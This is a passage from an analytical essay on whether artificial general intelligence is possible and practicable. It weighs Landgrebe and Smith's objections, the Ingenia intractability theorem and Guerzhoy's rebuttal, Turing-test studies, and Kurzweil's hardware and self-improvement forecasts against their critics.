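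Simon also distinguishes between modelling one particular brain and producing a mind of the same general kind. Nobody can predict days ahead exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but a computer can simulate a storm that behaves the way hurricanes do. Similarly, it may be impossible to build a copy of someone that would make all the same choices, especially the close ones, but an AGI doesn't have to copy anyone. Rapaport makes a related point when he asks whose brain the engineers should emulate, since people vary and a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range.

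This is the most damaging objection, I think it is fair to say, to the premise that software must reproduce the human neurocognitive system.

### How a brain copes with novelty

Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to new situations without any preparation, and they say the human brain has it. Since they are materialists, they must accept that some physical process produces this ability. If the brain has adequate models of its complex surroundings, then evolution and experience can produce such models, and we need a reason why training a machine can't. If it doesn't, then coping with novelty doesn't require adequate models, and a machine might manage without them too.

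Simon thinks people mostly "muddle through". Someone who can't work out whether it will rain on a given afternoon next month packs both an umbrella and suntan lotion. People get by with rules of thumb like this, though they sometimes lose their savings or offend their friends. A computer can also follow rules of thumb.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a brain copes because it is a complex system, while engineers can build only logic systems. But complexity alone doesn't explain the ability, since a hurricane is complex but not intelligent. They would have to identify what the brain's complexity contributes that computation can't, and Simon finds no clear example of an intellectual ability that requires it.

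Engineers also don't need to understand a skill before they build something that has it. In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith themselves observed that training can produce models that people couldn't have built by hand and often can't interpret. They allowed that something without human biology could come to hold convincing conversations if it had real intentions and could change itself as our ancestors did over some three million years. They deny only that people can engineer such a process.

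Their case seems stronger for practical intelligence, the largely unconscious skill that guides most of what people do. They argue that no relevant training data for it could ever exist, which continues Dreyfus's argument about tacit knowledge. That claim seems too strong, since laboratories do record robots handling objects. But nobody has recorded the sensations and small adjustments behind human skill on a scale comparable to the text on the Internet.

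### The earlier claim about conversation

The 2019 paper applied the same reasoning to conversation, so there are now some results to compare it with. Landgrebe and Smith argued that an AGI must be able to converse, and that no machine could do so in full generality. They set four conditions:

- The conversation can be of any length, and the person never has to make the special allowances people make for machines.
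- The machine does more than react to each remark.
- The conversation is spoken.
- The machine can see the person and respond to gestures and expressions.

Landgrebe and Smith thought human conversation was too varied for any amount of training data to cover, and that too much of its meaning was implicit. If some people catch fish in a stream "but one of them died", the listener has to work out whether a person or a fish died. A remark may also depend on something from several turns earlier, which violates an assumption of many standard models. Landgrebe and Smith expected most people talking to a machine to "rapidly sense" that something was wrong.

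In short typed conversations, people often can't tell a machine from a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants talked for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, 23% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) expected the local language and culture in Finland to make imitation harder. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

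Longer conversations may make the machine easier to detect. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the machine for a person. But they used an older model, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the extra time.

None of these tests meets all four conditions, so they don't refute the 2019 thesis, but they do count against the reasoning behind it. Even a five-minute chat on any subject can go in far more ways than any training set could cover, and it can be full of implicit meaning and references to earlier remarks. If those features made conversation mathematically impossible for machines, it is hard to see how a machine could manage even five minutes of it.

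### A prediction about new material

In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines would fail tests, including tests of abilities other than conversation, if the test material is kept out of training and continuously renewed. They argue that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material", where tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. They distrust most existing tests, citing flaws that OpenAI found in the programming test SWE-bench Verified, but they accept that a bad test doesn't show that an ability is absent.

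Taken literally, the prediction is already false. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ sequences of 20 words. Even if only one in a trillion made sense, 10⁴⁸ would remain, far more than any training set could contain. Models therefore respond to new sequences all the time, and some have written proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before.

Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean material that is new in kind, not just in wording. To test their thesis, they would have to specify how different a task must be from the training data and what score counts as failure, since they acknowledge that models still have some success on tests designed to prevent leaks. Examiners could then give people and machines the same unfamiliar tasks, with new tasks each round. If machines kept up with people over many rounds, the thesis would be very hard to defend. If they fell behind, that would be evidence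 about those machines, but it wouldn't show that no later machine could do better.

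## The claimed proof that learning a human-like mind is intractable

Landgrebe and Smith doubt that training can prepare a machine for cases unlike its data. A group led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij goes further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), claiming to have proved mathematically that even an engineer with perfect data couldn't train a machine to behave like a person. They call this result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who tries to build such a machine under ideal conditions. They grant that cognition is a form of computation, so some program behaves like a person, but they argue that finding such a program by machine learning is intractable. If they are right, AGI is possible in principle but not practicable by the method that nearly all AI developers use.

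### What intractability means

An intractable problem can be solved in principle, but the resources needed grow too fast with the size of the problem for any real computer. Suppose a lock has n on/off switches and opens at only one setting. Someone who learns nothing from a failed attempt may have to try all 2ⁿ settings. The table compares how long 2ⁿ steps and n³ steps take on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

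| n | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more switches in the same time. Computer scientists usually call a method tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Such a method runs in polynomial time.

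Proving that a problem has no polynomial-time method is usually very hard. Computer scientists often show instead that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast method, but nobody has proved it. The Ingenia theorem depends on a version of this belief that also covers methods using random numbers, so even a flawless proof would be conditional on that belief being true.

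### The AI-by-Learning problem

Dr Ingenia's task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program that behaves roughly as a person might when given a situation. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people did in them, all free of errors and drawn from exactly the right distribution. She can use any machine learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

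In the formal version, a situation s is a string of n binary digits and a behaviour b is another string of digits. D is the distribution that the pairs (s, b) come from. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the smaller set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. Dr Ingenia receives a number K and a way of sampling from D. With probability at least δ(n), she must find a program no longer than K, for an algorithm A, such that

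Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A responds to a random situation in a way a person might. The fraction on the right is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which the left side must exceed it. δ and ε only have to be "non-negligible", which means that for large n they are at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

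This is an extremely low standard. If two of ten possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice is right 20% of the time. With n = 100 and d = 2, the required margin is 1/10,000, so a program that was right 20.01% of the time would be good enough. Dr Ingenia is also allowed to fail on most of her attempts. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that real engineers, who have worse data and higher ambitions, must face a problem at least as hard as hers.

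### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof is by contradiction. Van Rooij and colleagues take a problem already known to be intractable and argue that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve that problem quickly. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction.

The known problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples (x, y), where x is a string of n binary digits and y is a single digit, along with a size limit k. The solver also has a guarantee that one of these is true:

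- **Perfect:** some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x every time.
- **Chance:** no program of size at most k, however slow, predicts y correctly more than a negligible amount above half the time.

The solver has to work out which of the two possibilities holds. This can be hard even though they are far apart, because a simple rule can produce digits that look random to anyone who doesn't know the rule, as good encryption does. *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) proved that learning efficient programs is NP-hard, and van Rooij and colleagues base their claim that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable on that result.

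Their reduction has five steps:

1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem and give its samples to M, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour.
3. Test the program that M produces on new samples and count its correct answers.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. Answer "perfect" if that program does noticeably better than chance, and "chance" if it doesn't.

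If a perfect program exists, M will sometimes find one that beats chance. Even if M succeeded in only one run out of a hundred, the probability that 1,000 runs would all fail would be about 1 in 23,000. If no program can beat chance, a program could pass the tests only by luck, and enough testing makes that very unlikely. The whole procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time with high probability. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so M can't exist.

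### The claim that present systems are decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system people build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which may seem human in casual use but will fail rigorous tests. They write that these systems, however much they improve, will be "off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations". They apply the same conclusion to individual abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, because people can use each in an unlimited range of situations.

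They also argue that engineers can't avoid the problem by building a mind in pieces. If engineers could quickly build and join the pieces, they could quickly build the whole, which the theorem rules out. This would be a direct argument against narrow systems adding up to AGI, but only if the theorem is sound.

The claim about existing systems is hard to accept even on the theorem's own terms. A random guess at the next word of a text, from a vocabulary of 50,000, is right about once in 50,000 attempts, and language models do far better than that on text written by people. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that text is only a small part of human behaviour, or that the problem is manageable when situations are simple. But intractability is about how fast the difficulty grows with the size of the problem, and the theorem doesn't specify a size at which learning becomes impractical, so it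 can't establish that any particular system has failed.

Van Rooij and colleagues have a better argument against people who call AGI inevitable. They say that to be certain a search will succeed, one needs a method that provably finds its object in a realistic time, and nobody has such a method for AGI. This argument holds whether or not the Ingenia theorem is true. It doesn't count against someone who thinks AGI is only likely, since engineers often succeed without a guarantee beforehand.

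### Guerzhoy's rebuttal

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy located an error in step 2 of the reduction. M is supposed to be a method for learning from human behaviour, but the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones that have nothing to do with people. M might work very well on human behaviour and fail on these samples, in which case it wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

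This switch is easy to miss because of how the 2024 paper uses the letter D. In the main text, D is the distribution of situations and human behaviours, but in the appendix, M has to learn "regardless of the distribution". Under that requirement, the proof can work, but AI-by-Learning becomes the problem of learning any efficiently computable rule from examples. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some of these rules are unlearnable. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover it from the output. Nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour follows rules like that.

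Human behaviour is highly structured. People mostly speak in grammatical sentences and mostly make legal moves when they play chess. A learner can therefore rule out a huge number of distributions before seeing any data, whereas the method in the proof must handle all of them.

This also undermines the claim that Dr Ingenia's problem is easier than a real engineer's. Van Rooij and colleagues made it easier by giving her perfect data and a low standard to meet, but harder by requiring her method to work on every distribution. Without knowing which effect is larger, one can't infer anything about how hard the real problem is.

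Guerzhoy tests the proof by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train and test image classifiers. The mathematics is the same if the situations are photographs and the behaviours are labels, so the proof would also imply that learning to classify the photographs is intractable. Yet in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network that classified them well. Either the proof is flawed, its formal statement doesn't capture what people mean by an intractable task, or the researchers somehow succeeded at a task that really is intractable.

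A determined defender of the proof could choose the last option, so Guerzhoy adds the much simpler task of learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A learner only has to average the pixels and find the cut-off. This is plainly tractable, but the argument would apply to it just as well.

The proof makes no use of the difference between a narrow task, such as sorting photographs, and general human cognition, though a defender might appeal to that difference. In 2026 the theorem's two lead proponents, van Rooij and Guest, restated it for psychologists in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*. They write that the Sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning, but they allow that AI systems may mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks". The article doesn't answer Guerzhoy's objection, which this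 concession makes harder to avoid. A proof that doesn't distinguish between narrow and general tasks can't explain why only the general ones are out of reach.

Guerzhoy first circulated the rebuttal as a preprint. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) lists it as published that year in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the theorem.

### Easy cases of hard problems

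The claimed proof contains an error familiar in the study of intractable problems. A proof that a class of problems is NP-hard applies to the worst cases in the class, and some of the other cases may be easy.

Guerzhoy's example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition is a set of alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". SAT is NP-hard in general. But if no condition has more than two alternatives, the problem is called 2-SAT, and a computer can solve it quickly even for a very long list. Each condition then works as an if-then rule. For example, "A or B" means that if A is false, B must be true. The computer follows chains of these rules and checks whether they force anything to be both true and false.

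So whether a case of SAT is hard depends on its structure. Similarly, proving that no method can learn every distribution leaves open whether some method can learn the distribution of human behaviour. That distribution might be like 2-SAT or like the hard cases, and neither van Rooij and colleagues nor Guerzhoy has shown which.

### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy thinks someone could try to prove the theorem for human behaviour specifically, but he sees serious obstacles. The proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. Rapaport made a similar point about proofs that cognition is noncomputable. A defender could instead try to show that human behaviour is almost arbitrary, so that a result about arbitrary distributions would still apply. That would be a remarkable discovery. The existing proof requires only that a computer can sample the distribution efficiently,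 which allows distributions in which people usually talk gibberish.

Another approach is to look for an unlearnable part of human behaviour. People can follow step-by-step procedures, so perhaps human behaviour includes the results of arbitrary algorithms, some of which nobody could learn from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is limited. They usually need pen and paper, and if the training data include the written steps, learning may become much easier.

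Leaving out the steps can make a problem impossible for uninteresting reasons. If someone encrypts messages with a secret list of random digits, using each digit only once, no learner can predict the encrypted text without the list. A person without the list couldn't predict it either, so this doesn't reveal a human ability that machines lack. The complicated algorithms that people carry out also tend to exist as computer code, which a learner could study. To repair the proof, someone would have to find something unlearnable that also matters for intelligence.

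It would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others before it has seen any data. Without such a bias, a learner has no basis for predicting labels it hasn't seen. For example, there are eight possible inputs of three binary digits, and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for labelling each input 0 or 1. After a learner has seen seven of the labels, two rules still fit, and they disagree about the eighth. If all 256 rules are equally likely, every learner will get the eighth label right half the time.

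Real problems aren't spread evenly over all possible rules. If the label is always the most common digit in the input, a learner that favours rules of this kind may need only a few examples. Convolutional networks, the type that succeeded on ImageNet, look for the same small patterns all over an image, which suits photographs because an object can appear anywhere in the frame. A proof that human behaviour is unlearnable would have to show that no bias engineers could build into a machine would suit it well enough. The existing proof doesn't show this, because it requires the learner to succeed on every distribution.

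Children provide some reason to think that a suitable bias exists. They learn to speak and behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples, presumably because they inherit brains well suited to it. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution took an immense amount of time to produce that bias, and that engineers may be unable to find it or a substitute. This may be true, but it is a different claim from the Ingenia theorem and would need its own proof.

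Guerzhoy makes a related argument about evolution. If no physical process could tractably produce beings with human-level language, our existence would be an exponentially unlikely accident, unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. He would sooner doubt the usual belief that P ≠ NP than accept such an accident. The argument has limited force against the Ingenia theorem, because evolution didn't learn from samples of human behaviour. And as with Chalmers's evolutionary argument, we could still exist by luck.

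None of this shows that AGI is learnable. Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable, and he accepts that people may never discover the right inductive biases. He thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates a system with human-level language, they will probably do so before anyone proves that such a system is possible.

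## Kurzweil's extrapolation from hardware and brain science

None of the attempted proofs that AGI is impossible has held up, but that doesn't make AGI practicable. The best-known positive case extrapolates from trends in technology. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, argued roughly as follows:

1. The amount of computing that $1,000 buys grows exponentially. It has done so through five kinds of machinery, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits.
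2. Matching a human brain takes about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and $1,000 will buy that much by about 2020.
3. Brain scanning is also improving exponentially. It will show researchers how the brain works, and software based on its methods will follow about ten years after the hardware.
4. Machines will therefore match people by the end of the 2020s, and their intelligence will then help to design better machines.
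5. By the mid-2040s, the computing capacity that people build each year will be a billion times that of all human brains. He dates the singularity to 2045 for this reason.

The billion is the ratio of projected computing power to the combined power of human brains. Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by then, and expects the world to spend $1 trillion a year on computing. That spending would buy 10³⁵ calculations per second, while ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each total 10²⁶.

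The choice of a billion is fairly arbitrary. By Kurzweil's own figures, the new computers built each year will equal all human brains combined in the early 2030s. AI Impacts points out that he doesn't explain why the profound disruption should wait until the mid-2040s. The date of 2045 is therefore much less certain than the calculation makes it look. The earlier steps matter more for whether AGI is practicable.

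### How much computing a brain does

Kurzweil estimates the brain's capacity by taking a part that researchers have imitated in software and scaling up. He gives three such estimates:

| Part of the brain | Calculations per second for that part | Scaled up by | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, detecting edges and motion | 10⁹ | 75,000 (weight) | about 10¹⁴ |
| Auditory regions, locating sounds | 10¹¹ | up to 1,000 (share of neurons) | about 10¹⁴ |
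| Piece of the cerebellum, 10,000 neurons | 10⁸ | 10 million (number of neurons) | about 10¹⁵ |

Kurzweil then uses 10¹⁶ calculations per second to be cautious. Copying a particular person's mind would take more, because the computer would have to simulate each connection between neurons. With 10¹⁴ connections, each active about a hundred times a second and needing 1,000 calculations per activation, the total is 10¹⁹ calculations per second.

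Kurzweil treats the agreement between his three estimates as corroboration, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because all three come from parts of the nervous system that handle sensation or movement, where the same circuit often repeats many times. Each estimate assumes that the rest of the brain, including the parts that handle reasoning and language, needs about as much computing for its size as these parts do.

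Kurzweil replies that precision hardly matters. If his estimate is a thousand times too low, the singularity would be delayed by only about eight years, and if it is a billion times too low, by about 21 years. These delays are short because he expects computing power per dollar to double in less than a year, and the doubling time to keep shrinking.

The 1992 workshop that Vinge described shows how this works with a slower trend. Estimates of how far the largest computers fell short of the brain ranged from a factor of 1,000 (about ten doublings) to a factor of 10 billion (about 33). At one doubling every 18 months, computers would close the first gap in 15 years and the second in 50, reaching parity in about 2008 or about 2043. Estimates that differ by a factor of ten million therefore give dates 35 years apart. The majority at the workshop expected parity in ten to forty years.

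The doubling time matters just as much. If computers took two and a half years to double in power, the same gaps would take 25 and 83 years to close. Being wrong about the brain by a factor of a thousand may distort a forecast less than assuming that computing power will keep doubling at the same rate.

Kurzweil correctly predicted that a supercomputer would reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second early in the 2010s. Japan's K computer did so in November 2011. He was too optimistic about the price of computing. In the book, he predicted that $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing by 2025 on the ordinary trend, by about 2023 according to a formula in the appendix, and by about 2020 if people also used specialised chips and borrowed idle computers over the Internet. In 2020, Nvidia's RTX 3080, a $700 graphics card, did about 3 × 10¹³ ordinary calculations per second, so $1,000 worth of such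 cards fell short by a factor of more than 200. Counting less precise arithmetic, which is good enough for many AI programs, narrows the gap but does not close it.

If the estimate of 10¹⁶ is right, at least one machine had the brain's capacity in 2011, but nobody knew how to make it think. This would not have surprised Kurzweil, who regarded hardware as necessary but not sufficient. Vinge also expected many false starts in developing the software, and thought self-aware machines would probably come only after computers were substantially more powerful than brains.

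### The complexity brake

Kurzweil's argument about software depends on neuroscience. He wrote that the resolution of brain-scanning tools was doubling every year, that databases of brain scans were growing about as fast, and that researchers turned this data into working models fairly quickly. He expected that in the 2020s billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its neurons from close up.

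Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed this step in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They accept that a singularity might happen one day, but argue that science doesn't advance the way computer chips do. Major discoveries come irregularly, and sometimes force researchers to reconsider what they thought was settled. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they also tend to need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress, which Allen and Greaves call the "complexity brake".

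They also argue that a detailed scan of the brain wouldn't be enough. In a passage that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes, they compare such a scan to a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy, which doesn't show a programmer how the parts work together in flight.

Kurzweil responds to the brain's complexity by arguing that a whole can be simpler to model than its parts. A pancreatic cell is enormously complicated, yet engineers can build a device that regulates insulin without simulating one. Similarly, a brain region may contain billions of neurons but only a limited number of types, arranged in a repeating pattern. Researchers would need to learn the pattern but could ignore most of the individual connections.

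This works well for the pancreas because biologists already knew what it does. An engineer who knows that a device must keep blood sugar within a certain range can ignore the cells. Nobody has an equally exact description of what the brain regions involved in reasoning do, so it is harder to know which details are safe to ignore.

In his reply, *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen and Greaves cited only a 2001 essay of his and had apparently not read the book. He also denied wanting to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. In a passage quoted in the economist Robin Hanson's *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, he says that researchers must learn how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, and can then use what they find to design AI.

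With that reply, Kurzweil gives up a possible escape from the complexity brake. Hanson thinks people could emulate a brain without understanding how it is organised, given a good enough scan and good models of each kind of cell. The emulation would work for the same reason the original does. This appeals to Hanson because he expects that understanding the brain's organisation will take a long time. Kurzweil wants that understanding, so his date depends on how fast it comes.

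Kurzweil gave growth rates for data about the brain, but neither he nor Allen measured progress in software. Kurzweil therefore had no measurement to support his ten-year gap between hardware and software, and AI Impacts finds it unclear whether the software would be ready in time. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* similarly argues that even if progress is slow and there is a long way to go, Allen needs some estimate of the speed and the distance to conclude that researchers won't get there by 2045.

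In *The Singularity Is Far*, a review of Kurzweil's book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubted that anyone could make such an estimate. He compared hard scientific problems to mountains in fog, where even the best climbers can't tell how far away the top is. If forced to guess, he would have said that human-level AI was many centuries or millennia away. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in a comment on the review that fog is no reason to think the summit is distant. People who don't know how to solve a problem can easily mistake their sense of its difficulty for evidence that the solution will take a long time. Aaronson's argument counts against his own guess as much as against Kurzweil's confidence in 2029.

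### Whether self-improvement runs away

Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that half a century of attempts to build a system that kept learning and improving had failed, and that critics had come to call the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". Believers in recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, expect a feedback loop once a system is good enough to start one.

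Kurzweil's version is less dramatic than Vinge's. He expects each generation of machine intelligence to help design the next, and thereby to keep the exponential trend going after people alone could no longer do so. The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), contains a simple model of this. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a given amount of money buys:

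V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

In the first equation, computing power is proportional to knowledge, W. In the second, the rate at which knowledge grows is proportional to computing power. Together they give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate keeps rising, and W grows as a double exponential. Kurzweil thinks this matches the historical data, in which computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by 2005.

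He also considers the equation dW/dt = Wᵃ. If a is greater than 1, W becomes infinite at a definite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. He sets this case aside because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy.

He doesn't discuss what happens if a is less than 1, although this is where self-improvement fails to run away. The exponent combines two effects, since better machines speed up research while the remaining discoveries get harder. Here is how W grows from a starting value of 1:

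| a | W at time 0.5 | W at time 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1.56 | 36 |
| 1 | 1.65 | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 2.00 | infinite since time 1 |

In all three cases better machines lead to better machines, but with a = ½ each doubling takes longer than the one before. The first two cases are hard to tell apart early on, so we could learn little about where the process leads from the first signs of AI speeding up AI research. AI systems already do part of the research at leading laboratories, which shows that the loop exists but not what the exponent is. Growth can even level off. If each generation adds half as much ability as the one before, the total of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2.

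Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, objected to this part of the forecast among others. McDermott (2006), in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI*, makes three criticisms, as Proulx (2007) summarises them:

- Kurzweil hasn't proved that a singularity is coming.
- People could scan a brain into a computer and still not understand intelligence.
- It is unrealistic to expect machines to increase their abilities without limit.

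Kurzweil can accept a physical limit on computation if it is high enough. He cites estimates that a kilogram of matter could perform at least 10⁴² calculations per second without producing much heat, which is 10²⁶ times his figure for a brain. But his hardware figures don't rule out that improvement could become very slow far below that limit, because good ideas become scarce or because experiments take months however clever the experimenter is.

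If McDermott is right about self-improvement, Vinge's runaway may never happen, but AGI is no less practicable. People would have to build the first AGI, or at least most of it, before it could take over improving itself.

### Goertzel's partial defence

Ben Goertzel replied to McDermott in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). He considered the singularity a serious hypothesis and thought AGI might be achievable within the lifetimes of people then living. But he found Kurzweil overconfident, and preferred Vinge's emphasis on how little anyone can know about what follows a singularity.

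Goertzel wanted forecasters to give confidence intervals with their dates, because people tend to be overconfident. He suggested that when uncertainty is this large, groups of experts should work out a range of scenarios instead of a single timetable. His own scenarios included steady incremental progress, dead ends, and several kinds of singularity, one of which was Kurzweil's.

He summarised Kurzweil's route as scanning brains, building emulations from the scans, studying the emulations, and using the results to design an AGI that could improve itself. This partly answers McDermott's second criticism. A scan doesn't explain intelligence, but researchers could pause a working emulation, copy it and change one part at a time, which they can't do with a living brain. They might learn a lot about intelligence this way, but they would have to get the emulation working first.

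Goertzel denied that AGI had to wait for any of this. He proposed putting learning programs into online virtual worlds, for example as talking parrots in Second Life. Each parrot would learn language by talking with thousands of users, and as the parrots grew more capable, people would increasingly treat them as members of their social networks. He thought this could work sooner than emulating a human brain.

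His parrots did not lead to today's general-purpose models, but his point about routes has held up well. Allen and Greaves had also considered building a mind from scratch. They judged it unlikely by 2045 because AI research wasn't improving exponentially and faced its own complexity brake.

### Brain maps and language models

Brain mapping has advanced, though by methods much slower than Kurzweil's travelling robots. Researchers cut preserved tissue into thin slices, photograph them with electron microscopes, and use AI to trace each neuron from slice to slice. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and more than 500 million connections. The project had also recorded the activity of tens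 of thousands of the same neurons while the mouse was alive.

A human brain is roughly a million times larger than that cubic millimetre, a difference of about 20 doublings. If the mapped volume doubled every year, as Kurzweil said the databases were doing, researchers would have a complete human map in about 2045. That would be far too late for his forecast of human-level AI by 2029, though he never thought such AI would require a map of every connection.

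Even a complete map would not be a working emulation. Biologists have had an almost complete wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but attempts to reproduce the worm's behaviour from it have only partly succeeded. The diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how chemical signals alter it, much as Allen and Greaves's bird diagram doesn't show how a bird flies. Work on the fly has been more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in the fly map the same simple firing rule, and their model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in tasting sugar and starting to feed. So a wiring diagram may be more useful than Allen and Greaves expected, at least for simple behaviour. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain in this detail, and a human emulation is much further off.

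Meanwhile, developers produced general-purpose models by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data. These networks are loosely based on an idea from biology, that many simple connected units can learn by adjusting their connections, so Kurzweil could count them among the biologically inspired methods he hoped for. But their designers created them without scanning brains or needing a theory of how people think.

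This is a problem for both sides of the 2011 argument. Kurzweil expected the software to come from understanding the brain. Allen and Greaves agreed that it had to, writing that "without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software". They were probably right that neuroscience wouldn't deliver that understanding on Kurzweil's schedule, but the delay mattered much less than they thought. They could still be right about AGI if the abilities models lack require a theory of cognition, but their argument gives no particular reason to expect this, since it would have applied equally to the abilities models now have.

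Kurzweil's hardware trend was more useful than his account of the software. Cheap computing made training on data practical, and the quantities are roughly those his estimate would suggest. A brain doing 10¹⁶ calculations per second would do about 10²⁵ in thirty years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4. The match is partly luck, because the estimate for the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and a language model learns very differently from a child. Even so, someone who ignored neuroscience and asked only when developers could afford thirty years of a brain's computing would have picked about the right decade.

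### What a trend line can establish

Current trends in computing are steep, but they aren't quite the ones Kurzweil plotted. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Kurzweil's trend concerns what a fixed sum buys, whereas Epoch's total also rises when companies spend more. Companies can't keep doubling their budgets for as long as engineers can keep improving chips.

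Kurzweil expected such trends to continue until they reached the limits of physics. Aaronson doubted this, partly because progress in transport and energy seemed to have slowed. Kurzweil replied that a new kind of machinery has taken over each time an old one reached its limits, and that the laws of physics allow vastly more computing. The second point is true but not very reassuring, because physics also allows much faster airliners than those in use. Further progress depends on whether someone can make the next improvement at a price others will pay.

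Even if a trend continues, it doesn't establish when an ability will arrive without separate evidence connecting the two. Kurzweil connected the hardware trend to AGI using an estimate of how much computing a brain does. If that estimate is right, and if an AGI needs as much computing as a brain, the trend gives the earliest date on which AGI is affordable. It gives no latest date, since people can have enough computers and still not know what software to run on them. AGI could also become affordable earlier if somebody finds a method that needs less computing than a brain.

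A newer trend, the fall in pretraining loss, comes closer to measuring what models can do. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, based on the probabilities it gave to the words that came next. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of this loss for its own models, tested on the company's code. The evaluator METR then calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual formulas relating loss to computing would have suggested a slowdown.

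This acceleration came after growth in worldwide sales of AI computing had slowed. OpenAI's own chip supply may have grown differently, but better training methods or data probably contributed a lot to the acceleration. A forecaster who looked only at hardware, or who extended the loss curve from 2025, would have missed it. Progress can rise above a trend as well as fall below it, which is as much a problem for sceptics who expect progress to tail off as for anyone who wants a precise date.

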